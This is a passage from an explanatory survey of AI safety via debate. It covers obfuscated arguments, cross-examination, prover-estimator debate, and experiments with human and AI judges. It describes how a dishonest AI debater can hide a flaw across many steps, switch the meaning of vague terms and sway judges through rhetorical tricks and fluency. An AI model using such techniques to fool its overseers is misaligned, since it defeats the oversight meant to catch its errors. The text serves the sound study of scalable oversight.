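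Further gaps appeared, and Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list the repairs made by December 2020:

- **True claims that mislead together.** If every claim is true, the honest debater has nothing false to attack. Each round therefore also includes the question of which answer the claims support, and the honest debater can make that the next subject.
- **Going in circles.** When the rules sometimes let the dishonest debater pick the next subject, that debater could return to the same question for ever. Picking a subject now costs a few points. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is will win the points back by exposing it, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument will keep paying and find nothing.
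- **Overconfidence.** Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. A debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore score the stated probabilities instead of counting wins. With a score based on natural logarithms, the exaggeration gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of about 0.09.

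### Cross-examination

The 250-character rounds also made it easier for a dishonest debater to use a vague term and decide later what it meant, because nobody had room to define every term. One debate was about an iceberg that floats in a tub and contains an air bubble. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

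"The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone displaces more water once it sinks, but the tub need not overflow, because the air no longer takes up room below the waterline. If the phrase includes the air, a larger displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement does not increase. The argument therefore fails under either meaning. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning supported the step being challenged, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the switch.

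Cross-examination is a rule against changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement to escape an attack. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent has since attacked, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. If it says "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. The opponent can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge any of the answers, so a copy that answers at random will soon contradict itself. Barnes and colleagues trace the idea to a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar device in complexity theory.

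A person can't be copied, so the human debaters needed a substitute for a saved copy. In one version, if an answer surprises the opponent, both debaters go back to the original statement, settle its meaning and replay the debate from there. In another, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement answers the question.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and is probably much larger, though the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several debates, but they worried about training AI systems under this rule. A debater would have an incentive to be unpredictable to its opponent, a copy of itself, while giving the same answers as its own earlier copies. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium for training to reach.

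In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people skilled in argument and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. Barnes and Christiano describe a screening test that accepted people who answered all five reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that judges would read carefully but still find the physics hard. By December the team had found that dishonest debaters could also use obfuscated arguments, and it had no rule that prevented this.

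### Questions with an answer at the back of the book

In all these tests the experimenters had an answer to check the verdict against, though for quantum computers it was only what experts believe. Most also gave the judge evidence that a debater could not fake, such as a pixel or a sentence from Wikipedia. Later researchers kept this design. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters could show the judge verified quotations from a story that the judge had not read. Leike and colleagues called the digit results promising but asked whether truth would keep its advantage where statements are harder to check. Irving and colleagues had noted that debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

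Barnes and colleagues dropped a physics question about the odd behaviour of a slinky, a toy made of a loose coiled spring, for a related reason. Videos show what the spring does, but none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation of why, and the team did not expect debate to work when a debater could offer only the observation. The lake plan has the opposite problem, because ecologists can offer many explanations but nobody can yet observe the lake in year fifteen. Cross-examination could make each debater define a healthy lake, but the experimenters would still have no known answer to check the verdict against.

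## False arguments whose flaw no one can find

An honest debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument for it is wrong. A dishonest debater can exploit this with obfuscated arguments of the kind Barnes and Christiano encountered in 2020.

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps. Exactly one step is false, and neither debater knows which. A judge who checks five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to have one false step, finding no error in five steps should raise the chance that it is sound from 50% to only about 51%. The judge would have to check 95 steps to have a 95% chance of catching the flaw, so the debate would save almost no work.

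The honest debater could object that such a long argument probably contains a mistake. If each of 100 steps is 99% likely to be true and the steps are independent, all of them hold only about 37% of the time. But a dishonest debater can raise the same objection against a sound argument of 100 steps. In both cases, one debater says the risk of a flaw is acceptable and the other says it is too high, so the judge can't accept the sound arguments without also accepting rigged ones.

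### How to hide a flaw

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but not which. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range. In the debate about counting primes, halving worked because Bob knew how many primes each half contained.

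This particular trick would probably not fool a judge. The honest debater can explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number, so a failed search counts for much more in the first case. Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic that leaves no such clue. Let F be the false claim that the lake will be healthy in year fifteen. The dishonest debater chooses a claim A that neither side can settle, for example that the tiny animals that eat algae will recover every winter, and argues:

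1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these steps is false. If A is true, the false step is step 2, which says that A implies F. If A is false, the false step is step 1, which asserts A, and step 2 counts as true because its premise is false. So if A has a 50% chance of being true, each step is equally likely to be the false one. The debater can then defend each step with a new uncertain claim, which produces four steps, only one of them false. Each further round doubles the number of steps, so after seven rounds in total there are 128, each with less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

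The debater looks for a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After many repetitions, the debater has either found a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. Barnes and Christiano believed they could do this for every physics question they had been studying, but they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. In a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes thought it plausible that the method fails for some claims, and that the honest debaters in 2020 could have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

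### Why honest arguments are long too

To convince a layperson, honest experts often need long arguments in which every step matters, so the simple defence of distrusting all such arguments would also hurt honest debaters. A physicist may see the answer at once after years of similar problems, but has to replace that intuition with many small steps for a judge who lacks the experience. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest arguments as trees of questions. With less than half of each tree filled in, there were about 30 questions. The largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was between a probability of nearly 100% and one of 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single small point, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

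AI systems could have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be short in a form an AI system can follow but far too long to write out in a form a person can follow. If the long version's length were the cube of the short one's, for example, a thousand steps would become a billion. The debaters then have to use the short version to decide which parts of the long one to examine, and a dishonest debater can choose parts where the short version doesn't help. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem by having debaters write out the whole argument, so it only applies to questions where the argument is short enough to write out.

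Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when it has many flaws. They thought that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. In complexity theory, limiting debate to such arguments reduces the class of problems it can solve from PSPACE to MA, where a complete proof is short enough for a fast judge to check using random choices.

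### Forecasts as long arguments

A forecast built as a causal story usually has many links, and the whole story is right only if every link holds. To predict that the lake will collapse, an ecologist might argue that the altered fish will eat more of the tiny animals, that the animals will not recover, that algae will spread, and that the algae will use up the oxygen the fish need. If the story has four such links a year for fifteen years, and each is independent and 98% likely, it has about a 30% chance of being right. The links are probably not independent, because one warm decade could change many of them at once. Without knowing how they are connected, the judge cannot calculate the overall chance.

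The opposite forecast, that the plan is safe for the lake, has a similar weakness because it holds only if every possible route to collapse is blocked. A dishonest debater can list a hundred routes and give a plausible reason why each is harmless, and the honest debater may strongly suspect that one reason is wrong without knowing which. A judge who happens to pick the flawed reason still cannot check it if it concerns year twelve, whereas a lucky random check in a physics puzzle would at least expose the mistake.

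### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) introduces a debate in which the honest side can win without finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
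2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She breaks the claim into a few subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining them, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true".
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Bob's new probabilities imply a new figure for the claim in step 2. Alice gains if it differs from his old figure in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
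5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, the judge decides it directly, and the verdict replaces Bob's new figure in the scoring.

Alice's average payoff from a round is

w × s × (new − old),

where "old" is Bob's earlier probability and "new" is the one that his later estimates, or the judge, imply. The sign s is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The weight w grows from round to round. If Bob gave a claim 60%, Alice said this was too low and his next estimates imply 80%, she gains 0.2w. Alice also receives a small starting payment, which is larger on average when Bob gives her original answer a higher probability. Bob's payoff is always the negative of hers.

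Hiding a flaw gains Alice almost nothing. Suppose she divides the rigged argument of 100 steps into ten groups of ten. Bob knows that one group contains a mistake but not which one, so he gives each group a 90% chance of being sound. Alice picks a group and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the group is sound, and she gains 0.1. Otherwise it contains the mistake, and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and it is the same if she says "too high". Her starting reward is also close to zero, because Bob gave her false answer a low probability.

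An honest Alice needs protection from a Bob who gives every claim a low probability. Suppose he gives a true claim only 10%. If he then estimates the subclaims accurately, the probability they imply for the original claim is much higher, and Alice gains the difference. If he keeps underestimating, the judge corrects him in the last round. Because the weights grow each round, Alice gains more from that correction than she lost earlier.

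### The stability condition

Honest arguments win only if small errors in the subclaims cannot overturn the conclusion. The 2025 version of the paper defined this condition incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected it. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong.

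The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug. Suppose 60 of 90 studies do. The drug loses its majority only if at least 15 of those 60, or a quarter, are wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong at most 4% of the time, even if the errors are linked. For an argument in which all 100 steps must hold, ρ is 100, so the conclusion can be certain to be wrong even when each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, as in the rigged argument.

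The theorem has two parts:

- **Honest arguments can win.** If Alice has a ρ-stable argument and knows the right answer to every subclaim, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by telling the truth, whatever Bob does. Here d is the number of levels into which she divides the argument.
- **Dishonest arguments don't pay.** Whatever Alice does, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to about p/ρ^(d+1), where p is the share of questions she answers correctly. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

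Together, these give Alice a reason to answer correctly as often as she can. But the conditions are strict. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the paper's guarantee of correct answers on more than 95% of questions applies only if Alice lacks a stable argument on at most about one question in 25,600.

The theorem also does not explain how to train Bob. The proof constructs his strategy using a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so it shows that a good strategy exists but gives no practical way to find it. The bound on Bob's extra computation includes a factor that is about 4,000 when Alice offers four subclaims at a time and about a billion when she offers ten. Irving added in the 2025 discussion that Bob must know roughly what Alice knows. If Alice is a much stronger system, she may know where the flaw is and steer the debate away from it.

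When the stability condition fails, Alice loses on average even if her answer is true, because the protocol cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. The user then gets no answer. A rejection therefore isn't evidence that the claim is false, and a judge who treated it as evidence could reject a correct warning about the lake.

Later work suggests that better rules alone won't remove this limit. In the October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, weighted towards those that matter most, and the debate continues there. If Alice's answer is false, each level has at least a 1/ρ chance of leading to a false subclaim. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, and about 300 debates catch her 99% of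 the time. If each level had ten subclaims that all had to hold, the chance for a single debate could fall to 1 in 1,000. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if human judgment is available to it only through questions and verdicts. Doing better might require something like reading the program behind a person's judgment, which they consider implausible.

### Would claims about distant outcomes qualify?

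Nobody has measured how often real questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave this open, though they report a proof that such arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth. Barnes replied that the condition in the 2025 version excluded any argument in which errors can build up, and that the protocol did not solve the original physics examples. The corrected definition allows errors to build up to some extent, but a long argument in which every step must be correct still has a high ρ.

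Forecasts that rest on many past cases have the best chance of qualifying. If an agency had released the same altered fish into 90 lakes and 60 were still healthy fifteen years later, the claim that most such lakes stay healthy would be as stable as the one about the drug. For a new fish, the agency would have no such record and would have to rely on ecological models and causal stories.

An agency could try to get around this by replacing the forecast with the claim that most published studies predict a healthy lake. That claim might well be stable, but if most of the studies share a mistaken assumption about the tiny animals, a debate could correctly establish what they predict and the lake could still collapse. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge given three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent. Alice must also know the right answer to every subclaim, and she probably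 doesn't know the answers to those about a new fish in year twelve. Together, these conditions probably rule out most forecasts about new interventions with slow effects.

### A first training test

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with a version of the protocol on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both debaters began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. The researchers updated the estimator every round, to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger models' verdicts, and the prover every fifth round.

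Neither debater learned much in up to 100 rounds. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover hardly changed from its starting point, and its average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did not learn reliably either, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

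Guan and Hou see a basic mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, but their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models were too weak to break a claim into sensible parts. They kept the debates shallow to save computation and included no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test whether the protocol defeats obfuscation. Even this setup depended on near-term verification, because the estimator learned from the stronger models' verdicts on its subclaims, which those models could give immediately by consulting the passage.

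## Whether debate leads human judges to the truth

An honest debater who finds the flaw in an argument still has to convince the judge that it is there. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether this happens with more than a thousand people, using questions whose answers the researchers knew. The first studies found no benefit from debate. Most later ones found some, but the benefit depends on what the judge can see and already believes.

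### Early tests on short stories

The first studies took their questions from QuALITY, the set that Guan and Hou later used for training. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The writers argued either for the right answer to a question or for a tempting wrong one, in up to 500 characters with one to three quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the whole story. They saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with the quotations and both arguments. They did best with the quotations but not the arguments. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments.

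In that study, neither writer could answer the other, so the team added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Sixteen judges, picked for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could decline to answer. With the story and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With the arguments and rebuttals added, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers read a sample of the arguments and rated those for the right answers more highly than those for the wrong ones, so weak honest arguments probably weren't why the debates didn't help.

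Michael and colleagues then tested debate with judges who could not read the story. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer without an opponent. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which a system has learned to sound right whether or not it is. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When the consultant defended the wrong answer, judges chose it 40% of the time.

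The judges also stated how sure they were, and their score was

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who said "50%" at the start and stopped would score −1. The average was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy, so the typical judge would have done better to ignore the consultant and toss a coin. This is possible at 74% accuracy because the score punishes confident mistakes. Someone 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3.

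When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, the advantage disappeared, with 78% accuracy for debate and 80% for consultancy. A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a better result from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. People who saw only the question and two possible answers were right 60% of the time. Consultancy raised this to 78% and debate to 88%. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. When judges of a debate went wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

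### Why hiding the story matters

These studies used similar questions and reached opposite results. The 2022 judges could look at the story, so they already did fairly well without arguments, and reading an argument left them less time to read the story. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges could not see the story, so almost any information about it would have helped them. The rise from 60% to 88% therefore partly reflects judges learning what happens in the story. The studies also differed in other ways, such as the length of the exchanges, so the hidden story may not explain the whole difference in results.

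Consultancy is a fairer baseline because a consultant also supplies quotations. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges saw an average of 5.8% of the story in consultancies and only 3.5% in debates, so the extra ten points of accuracy in debates can't have come from seeing more text. They more likely came from having an opponent who could quote the passage that a dishonest consultant would leave out. Judges' failure to get such evidence from the consultant was a factor in 52% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancies.

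The honest debater could also prove that a quotation came from the hidden story, because software checked each one against the text. A debater could still choose a misleading sentence but could not invent one. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Their result therefore supports debate about a text that both sides can quote, but it is much weaker evidence for debate when neither side has anything the judge can trust.

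Finally, people rarely have opinions about a story they have never read. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's initial confidence was within five percentage points of 50%. A fisheries official who has spent twenty years releasing fish into lakes would not start so close to 50% on a question about that practice.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Belief bias is the tendency to accept a poor argument because its conclusion fits what one already thinks, or to reject a good one because it doesn't. People whose general view is correct can have it too. Someone who rightly believes that masks reduce infection may misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones, because it sounds like an argument against masks.

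The mask example comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025). They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultants, and could cite reference sources. Each judge gave a verdict before and after the exchange.

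| Judges | Debate: correct before → after | Consultancy: correct before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. It beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among sceptics, though the lead among sceptics could be due to chance.

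Most of that lead came from protecting judges who were right at the start. Judges who began with the true answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when a consultant argued for a false one. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. The evidence that debate corrects firm errors is much weaker. Among judges who were wrong and at least 70% confident, debate corrected 33.3% and consultancy 41.9%, a gap that could also be due to chance. An opponent can stop a persuasive adviser from talking people out of the truth, but belief bias is mainly a problem in people who start out confident and wrong.

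Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied such people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 participants considered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and about half began with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific point for three turns each, in at most 100 words a turn. Each participant saw only one debate, unlike Rahman and colleagues' judges, so nothing could carry over from an earlier one.

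Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant gain (p = .028). It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The comparison somewhat overstates debate's benefit because the debate group happened to start below chance. If debate had only made these judges unsure enough to guess, their accuracy would have risen to 50%, which accounts for more than half of the gain. The percentages imply about 92 judges in this group, too few to be confident that 57.6% is better than chance.

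Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to a related question. Another group of judges watched a debate on one point and then answered a question about a different point within the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, against 50.6% on the earlier question. The researchers say the benefit appears to transfer, because 58.4% is close to the result for judges asked about the point that was debated. But the difference from chance was not significant (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests), and the plausible range of 49% to 67% is compatible with either a useful amount of transfer or none.

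### Rhetorical tricks

A judge's random errors do little lasting harm in training, because they favour each side about equally and average out over many verdicts. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a debater can learn to exploit them, a practice called judge hacking. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists idiosyncratic beliefs, limited attention and moral blind spots among the possible sources of systematic error.

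Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four ways of exploiting a judge, using four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use technical jargon, contain logical fallacies, or fix an early impression in the judge's mind. The rewritten side was telling the truth in only some of the debates. Each of the 369 participants judged a single debate.

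The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the four individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant on its own. In training, a shift of this size can make lying the better strategy, because a false answer that would normally win 46% of debates would win 54.6% with the rewriting.

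Two features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be in a live debate. Liu and colleagues tested every rewritten dialogue on six AI judges and kept it only if it swayed at least one towards the rewritten side and none away from it. They revised the failures until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks selected for swaying AI judges, although training would also select for tricks that work. The researchers also left the opponent's speeches unchanged from the original debate, so the opponent could not point out the jargon or the fallacy, and such rebuttals are the main protection that debate is supposed to provide.

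That protection might help if judges listened to the warning. Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had been manipulated. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This difference does not establish that noticing manipulation makes it less effective, because participants were asked which side had been manipulated after they gave their verdict, and people may be more likely to see bias in a side they have just rejected.

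Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, whereas moving second was an advantage in the pixel game. However, the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap might only mean that the stories where it spoke second were harder.

### When both sides are persuasive

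Liu and colleagues gave only one side the trick at a time. In real debate training, both sides could use it, and both would be very good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive current systems are. Members of the public in Britain discussed political issues by text with either an AI system or a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

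The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners also could not tell who was misleading them, as their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

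Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. The fading is reassuring for elections, but it doesn't help in training, where the system's reward depends on the judge's immediate verdict.

Nobody in these conversations argued back, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. An equally persuasive opponent should cancel some of the advantage that fluency gives a speaker. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the altered fish will ruin the lake, which is odds of 3 to 7. If one debater's fluency multiplies those odds by four and the other's divides them by four, the odds remain 3 to 7. The judge still starts out doubting the warning, however well matched the debaters are. To side with the warning, which is true in this example, the judge needs evidence that multiplies the odds by more than 7/3, or about 2.3.

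Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both imposed word limits, which should keep debaters from gaining an advantage by saying more. But refuting a claim still takes more effort than making one. A dishonest debater can fit six false claims into 100 words, and the honest debater then has only 100 words to answer all six. Barnes and colleagues' 2020 rule that each round pursue a single objection would help, but in most experiments with human judges, people read a whole transcript and decided which side had the better case.

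Two copies of the same model may also differ in skill depending on which side they defend. In Michael and colleagues' AI consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, apparently because its lies were clumsy enough to notice. But rewarding a model for winning would encourage it to lie more convincingly. More encouragingly, Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge became more accurate when both debaters were made more persuasive, and less accurate when a lone consultant was. However, the honest side in their debates could always support its case with verified quotations.

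### Juries

A jury can correct some of these errors. If three judges are each right 58% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 62% of the time, and larger juries do better. But majority voting lowers accuracy when judges are wrong more often than right. If three judges, also independently, are each right 41% of the time, a majority of them will be right only about 37% of the time.

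Carro and colleagues tried several ways of combining judgments. In one, people who had read the same debate discussed it in small groups, and in another, a person discussed it with two AI models. The researchers also grouped individual verdicts and counted them as votes, weighted either equally or by each judge's stated confidence. Under confidence weighting, one judge who is 90% confident outvotes two opposing judges who are 40% and 35% confident.

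| Method | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Only the two voting methods produced statistically significant gains. Discussion added almost nothing to what people had already learned from the debate. The voting figures come from reanalyzing verdicts collected for the other tests, so confirming them requires a new experiment.

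Weighting votes by confidence works if confident judges are more often right. In this study, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence. Rahman and colleagues found that their judges were overconfident, most of all when they claimed to be more than 80% sure. A debater trained against a weighted jury would also gain by making a few jurors very confident, which might be easier than persuading most of the jury.

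Juries do little to correct errors that the jurors share. If almost everyone is inclined to trust the longer speech, adding more people makes the wrong verdict more likely. Choosing jurors with different backgrounds and opinions should help, because they are less likely to make the same mistake, but there is little evidence for this so far. Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped large panels of AI judges only when the panels mixed models and personas, and they did not vary the human groups in this way. In the lake example, fisheries officials might all believe that a bigger catch means a healthier lake, and adding ecologists would make the jury less uniform.

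### Questions with settled answers

As in OpenAI's tests, every experiment that scored accuracy used questions with known answers, which were either facts in a story or published scientific findings. Rahman and colleagues excluded claims whose truth depends heavily on the date. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about policies, which have no agreed right answer, so they measured only whether opinions changed.

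The questions were also fairly simple. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were hard because the topics were unfamiliar, not because they required many steps of reasoning or long-term planning. They wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have specialists check them. Michael and colleagues caution that debate may behave differently on political or ethical questions and on those that draw on large bodies of scientific knowledge.

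A debate about the lake would partly resemble these tests, because the debaters could show the judge verified quotations from survey data the judge had not read. The experiments give some reason to think the judge would then better understand what the survey found. But in a reading test, the honest debater can settle a dispute by quoting the passage where the event takes place. The debaters could not settle a question about year fifteen this way, because the survey has no data from that year.

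## AI judges and models trained by debate

Training a language model by debate takes more verdicts than people can supply. A single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, or word fragments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about research at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton call it hopelessly impractical to get fast human judgments on work that long. They expect developers to train each new model on the verdicts of the current one, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that supervision gets harder as the capability gap between the system and its overseer grows, so DeepMind's plans do not rely on human overseers alone.

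Researchers usually make the AI judge weaker than the debaters, to imitate a person supervising a more capable system. If a weak model reaches better verdicts after hearing stronger ones argue, a person might too. But a model is a doubtful substitute for a person, because it has often learned from much the same data as the debaters. Carro and colleagues also found that debate corrected people's judgments but not those of weaker AI models. Results with AI judges apply more directly if developers use older models to judge newer ones.

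### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Michael et al. and Khan et al. hid the story from their judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel et al. (2024) asked whether debate also helps a judge who has the same information as the debaters but less skill. They used nine sets of questions, including reading tests, mathematics, logic and college-level questions with images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were another copy and three weaker models.

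Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but the gains over a judge answering alone were mixed. When the judge could not see the text, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though letting the judge read the text worked better. When nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 gained a little and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain. The weakest judge and the judge that was as strong as the debaters both did worse with a debate than without one. Extra rounds of debate made no measurable difference.

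Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have given anyway. Weak judges caught wrong answers much more often when an opponent replied, but they also rejected a few more right ones. That tradeoff is useful in training, because approving a mistake makes it more common. However, the models were only prompted to debate, not trained to, and all of them are now old.

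### A critic who knows better

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran a similar test with newer models. One model, the generator, solved a problem. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and the two could then reply to each other. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The baseline was consultancy, in which the generator defended its solution. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles, all of which a computer can mark.

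The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself: without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
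| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

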